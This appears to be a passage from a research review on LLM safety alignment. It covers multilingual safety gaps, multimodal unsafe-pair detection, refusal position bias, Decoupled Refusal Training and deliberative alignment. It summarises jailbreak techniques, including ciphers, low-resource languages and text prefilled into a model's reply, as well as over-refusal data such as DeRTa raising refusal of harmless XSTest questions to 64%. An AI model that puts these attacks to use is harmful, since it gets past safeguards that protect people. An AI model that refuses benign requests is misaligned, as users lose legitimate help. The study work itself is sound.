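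Banerjee and colleagues also ran XSafety on four newer open models. Before any editing, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers 13% of the time in Bengali and 12% in English, and the other three models were slightly safer in Bengali than in English. The gap may have closed, or the models may have looked safe in Bengali only because they understood it poorly, as Maddula's did in Base64. On another test, the original attack success rates for low-resource languages are often above 60% according to the paper's text, but between 5% and 52% in its results table.

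In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) concluded that the gap persists. They also criticized benchmarks made of translated questions for missing culture-specific harms. XSafety has this weakness because the group removed culture-specific items. Newer benchmarks such as LinguaSafe include questions written by native speakers.

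Many languages are still far from having a meaningful safety test. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) considered which of Africa's more than 2,000 languages could join safety benchmarks. They put all but 58 in the lowest category, for languages that still need basic support. Also, most of the detailed evidence about why safety fails to transfer comes from small open models, which researchers can inspect, and it is of little use for estimating the size of the gap in the leading commercial models of 2026.

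### Combined images and text

Tu's group later tested whether models that accept images can tell when an image and a sentence are unsafe together. The paper, *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, ACL 2025), has Tu as corresponding author. Its benchmark, MMSafeAware, has 1,500 pairs covering 29 scenarios. In 1,000 of them, the image and the sentence are each harmless alone but unsafe in combination. In the other 500, the image or the sentence looks unsafe alone but the combination is harmless, as when the word "shoot" appears with a photo of a basketball game. Three annotators checked every pair, and the group discarded 4.7%.

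The group asked nine models whether each sentence was safe given the image. GPT-4V wrongly accepted 36.1% of the ordinary unsafe pairs and wrongly rejected about 59% of the harmless ones. Claude 3 rejected every ordinary unsafe pair, but also 98.9% of the harmless ones. Its total score of 66.7% was the highest of any model, but a program that always answered "unsafe" would get the same score. If the two parts of the benchmark counted equally, that program would score 50% and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, would score roughly 60%. People scored 92.9% on the original measure.

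MMSafeAware tests whether a model recognizes unsafe content, not whether it would produce any, but it does help explain how safety judgments go wrong. The most common failure was judging from only part of the input. In one example, the open model LLaVA reacted to the word "kill" and largely ignored an image that made the sentence harmless. A model that relies on alarming words will reject harmless requests that contain them and miss harmful ones that don't.

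Most of the remedies reduced one kind of error but increased the other. A general reminder to answer safely raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on unsafe pairs from 75.0% to 80.9% but lowered it on harmless pairs from 39.3% to 31.2%. A similar reminder had reduced unsafe answers on XSafety, but that benchmark has no matching set of harmless questions, so it couldn't show whether accuracy on those fell. Telling the models to consider the sentence in the context of the image worked better, raising Gemini 1.5's total accuracy from 65.5% to 73.3%. Training open models to reason through the image was less successful. It raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy on harmless pairs from 13.7% to 35.6% but lowered it on unsafe pairs from 90.9% to 58.1%.

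## Training refusals that hold in new situations

Reminders and extra instructions don't change what a model has learned. Tu's group also tried to improve the safety training itself. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (ACL 2025, with Yuan as first author and Tu as last), they traced many jailbreaks to training data in which refusals nearly always come at the very start of the reply.

### Refusal position bias

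The group calls this pattern refusal position bias and found its effects in Meta's LLaMA3 models. They gave LLaMA3-8B-Instruct 800 test queries, all disguised harmful requests. In 478 replies, a refusal word such as "sorry" appeared within the first five tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes). A refusal word appeared later in only two replies. The larger 70B version refused at the start 441 times and later only twice.

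The group sees two problems with training a model to refuse only at the start of a reply. The model must decide from the request alone, and the purpose of a disguised request may not be clear until the model has begun to answer. The model also hasn't learned to stop partway through a reply, because its training included no examples of that.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, reached much the same diagnosis at about the same time. They start from the way a model writes, one token after another:

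P(harmful reply) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first token's probability. The model then looks safe in ordinary tests, but if anything gets it past that token, the rest of the harmful reply is as likely as it was before training.

Qi and colleagues found that real models come close to this. Before safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests. When they made its replies begin with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A few opening words therefore had most of the effect of safety training. When they compared safety-trained models with the originals token by token along harmful replies, the two differed mainly over the first few tokens.

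The usual training methods make this shortcut easy. People don't naturally write examples in which the assistant starts to help and then refuses. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill the gap, because it scores the model's own replies. Once those reliably open with a refusal, they rarely go on to harmful content, so there is little to penalize. The model can write at any position in a reply, but its safety training covers only the first few. This resembles mismatched generalization, with position taking the place of language or code.

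Models seem to have the information needed to refuse partway through a reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers measured models' internal states at different points in a reply and found that harmful content became easier to detect as the reply went on. The signal was clear at an inserted copy of the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, but much weaker at the ordinary words of the reply.

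### How Decoupled Refusal Training works

The group's remedy, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), teaches a model to refuse at any point. Each training example consists of a harmful request *q*, a safe reply *r* and a harmful reply *h*. Training minimizes the average of

−log P(*r* | *q*, first *k* tokens of *h*) − Σ<sub>t</sub> log P("sorry" | *q*, first *t* − 1 tokens of *h*)

where *t* runs from 1 to the length of *h*.

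The first term trains the model to give the safe reply after a harmful opening. The length of the opening, *k*, is random and ranges from zero to the full length of the harmful reply. The second term trains the model to predict "sorry" as the next token at every position in the harmful reply.

Suppose the harmful reply is 100 tokens long and *k* happens to be 37. The first term trains the model to give the safe reply after 37 harmful tokens, which is one transition from harm to refusal. The second term trains it to predict "sorry" after every number of harmful tokens from 0 to 99, which makes 100 transitions from the same example.

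Both terms use the harmful text only as input, so neither rewards the model for producing it. If the text were also a training target, the model would learn to write harmful content first and an apology afterwards.

### Results and the contribution of each term

The group trained models on 60,000 ordinary instructions and 3,000 harmful ones. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe replies, and a copy of LLaMA3 that the group had trained to give harmful replies wrote the harmful replies. For comparison, the group gave the same starting models ordinary safety training with 6,000 examples. They tested the large models with six kinds of attack, using up to 200 harmful questions for each, and people judged the answers. The helpfulness score is the average of results on tests of mathematics, knowledge and general instructions.

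| Model | Attack success before | with DeRTa | Helpfulness before | with DeRTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8×7B | 77.1% | 12.6% | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 70.6% | 8.8% | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 34.9% | 2.2% | 89.3 | 87.0 |

"Before" means ordinary safety training for the first two models and Meta's own, much more extensive training for the third. The Mistral averages are calculated from the paper's results for each attack and differ from the 79.1% and 8.7% stated in its text. Helpfulness barely changed in the first two models but fell by about two points in the third, the only one that was already a finished product.

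Most of the improvement came from the second term. On LLaMA3-70B, the first term alone reduced average attack success from 70.6% to 47.3%, the second alone to 14.6%, and the two together to 8.8%. Against two of the six attacks, the first term didn't help, while the second reduced success from 86.0% to 28.0% for one and from 76.0% to 36.0% for the other.

Qi and colleagues' remedy resembles the first term. They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal follows a harmful opening. When a reply already contained 40 harmful tokens, the original model went on to give a harmful answer 57.0% of the time and the retrained one 4.5%. The success rate of a different kind of attack fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. This fits the DeRTa results, in which single transitions helped with some attacks much more than others.

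Exposure to harmful replies doesn't explain the second term's success either. The group used the same harmful replies in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two replies without a separate reward model. DPO reduced the success of most attacks but made no difference to one that DeRTa largely stopped. However, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged version of DPO that suppressed unsafe text much more strongly well into the reply, with an average suppression score of 9.0 between the 20th and 100th tokens, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

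A late refusal is of little use if the model has already given harmful instructions. The group checked for this and found that the DeRTa model almost always refused before giving any harmful steps. They also designed an attack to exploit the model's reliance on "sorry". It failed on every query they tried, though they don't claim to have ruled out such attacks.

SelfCipher succeeded 51.5% of the time on LLaMA3-70B after ordinary safety training and never after DeRTa, but it also never succeeded on Meta's Instruct version. The group didn't test DeRTa on CipherChat's real ciphers. DeRTa's second term teaches a model to recognize harmful plain English text as it unfolds, and a harmful reply in Caesar or Morse would look very different, so DeRTa may have the same gap in coverage that the cipher paper described.

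### English-only training in five languages

Questions in different human languages are a partial test of whether refusals hold in new situations. The group asked the DeRTa version of LLaMA3-70B crime questions from XSafety, 200 in each of English, French, Spanish, German and Chinese. The training data was only in English, and the method depends on an English word, but the group reports that the model stayed safe in all five languages.

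This is evidence against the pessimistic reading of the cipher paper, that every kind of input needs its own training examples, but it fits the paper's narrower claim.

The test was also easy, because the questions were not disguised and all five languages have plenty of text online. The group reports no comparison with ordinary safety training, so DeRTa may not be the reason for the transfer. In the LASA experiments, ordinary training also carried over well to Thai, and the serious failures were in languages like Swahili.

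*Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from controlled experiments with DPO. Training only in English did not make models safe across languages, even for the categories of harm it covered. Training on several languages could improve safety without reducing scores on a multilingual test of general knowledge. Both results fit the conclusion that Wang, Tu and colleagues drew from XSafety.

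### The cost in harmless requests

DeRTa made over-refusal much worse. The group measured it with XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python program. LLaMA3-70B refused 18.8% of the harmless questions after ordinary safety training and 64.0% after DeRTa. The helpfulness score did not reflect this increase because it was based on problems in mathematics and general knowledge, which rarely look dangerous.

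Adding 200 borderline examples to the training data brought over-refusal down to 18.0%, while average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. That is a good trade-off, but the 200 examples came from XSTest, and the group measured over-refusal on the rest of it. The model may have learned the style of the test as well as the distinction it tests. Borderline questions from another source would be a better check.

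The training and tests also used only single exchanges, though the group expects the method to extend to longer conversations. Refusing late might be especially useful in those, because a harmful purpose can emerge gradually, and so might recognizing that an alarming word was harmless in context.

### Models that play villains badly

Harmful-looking text can also be harmless in fiction. For *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), a study of role-play, Yi, Tu and colleagues chose 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels, and told each model to act as an expert actor. An AI judge listed how each performance departed from the character and rated how serious each departure was. Scores started at 5, with points deducted for these departures and a small increase for longer dialogues.

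The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, who were selfish but not malicious. In one scene, two scheming rulers were supposed to manipulate each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and threats. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceit more strongly than plain aggression, so models write aggression where the role calls for deceit.

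Some of their figures don't fit that explanation well. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked 16th of 18 models at playing villains, which they attribute to its strong safety training, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked lower. Among the ten most common character traits, models portrayed loyalty worst in villains, and safety training is unlikely to discourage loyalty. Villains may simply be harder to write, because they often combine bad motives with patience and charm.

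If safety training is part of the reason models play villains badly, over-refusal figures understate its drawbacks. XSTest would not detect this problem, because a model that plays a villain badly hasn't refused the request.

### Reasoning about the rules

DeRTa teaches refusal through examples, so the model has to infer what they have in common. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, an ICML 2025 paper, reports that models trained only to refuse tend to learn superficial cues. The researchers sampled several answers to each unfamiliar kind of jailbreak and kept the best. Safety improved considerably as the number of answers grew, so the models often had the knowledge to refuse but didn't use it reliably.

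OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to make models use that knowledge. The company first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then adds the relevant safety rules to the prompts and collects answers in which the model reasons about them. A second model, which also has the rules, filters out the poor answers. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. Finally, reinforcement learning improves the reasoning.

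In OpenAI's example, a user sends o1 a request in ROT13, a cipher that GPT-4 could not reliably follow, with instructions meant to make it comply. o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, recognizes that it concerns illegal activity, consults the policy and refuses. Decoding turns the request into ordinary language, where safety training applies. Similarly, ChatGPT gave safer answers in other languages when it thought in English first.

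The company chose this example, so we can't infer from it how often o1 succeeds. OpenAI reports strong generalization to safety problems unlike those in training. It also found that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests on XSTest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, welcomed the results but pointed out that people had designed these jailbreaks for models that don't reason this way. Attacks aimed at the reasoning might work better.

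Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that the method can leave old behavior in place. They used reasoning models as teachers for six smaller open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers, and a larger or safer teacher did not always produce a safer student. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time.

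The unsafe answers also had internal representations closer to those of the original, untrained student. This fits Shida and colleagues' argument that training makes refusal more likely without removing the underlying ability. Pathmanathan and Huang used this pattern to choose whichever of the eight answers had representations least like the original model's. Attack success fell by 28% to 35% of its previous level on three benchmarks. Scores also fell by 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge, though they describe the loss of general ability as minimal, and the model must generate eight answers for every one it delivers. Their results may not apply to OpenAI's models, which are larger and learn from their own reasoning instead of a different model's.

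Other evidence from OpenAI suggests that good behavior can spread well beyond its training examples. The company reports on its alignment blog that rewarding beneficial traits in one domain also improved behavior in seemingly unrelated domains, and made models harder to push towards harm with hostile prompts or further training.

### How recent open models compare

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison of these approaches in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* They tested 32 open models from 13 families, released between September 2023 and December 2025, with 56 jailbreak techniques and several further attacks, and ranked the models by their worst results. The three safest were GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which reason before they answer. Shida and colleagues describe deliberative alignment in GPT-OSS-20B.

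Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning and training methods matter more than size. The smaller GPT-OSS model did better than the larger one, which is further evidence that a more capable model need not be less safe. But the models differed in many ways besides reasoning, and Gemma-3-27B reached the top five without it.

Reasoning ability also didn't protect models whose developers added it carelessly. The versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model were consistently less safe than the models they started from. Even training a model to copy refusals can make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three small open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini on multilingual requests. Jailbreaks then succeeded more often against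 all three, by as much as 16.6 percentage points.

Qi and colleagues had found that later training may do such damage by changing the first few tokens of a model's replies. Further training on harmless conversation summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they limited how much the training could alter those tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarize almost as well.

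Refusal position bias was still common in the models that Li and colleagues tested. They added the same kind of misleading text either to the end of the user's request or to the beginning of the model's reply. Attack success rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points when the text was in the request and by about 35 to 41 points when it was in the reply. For Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, adding the text to the reply raised attack success from 0.6% to 96.5%.
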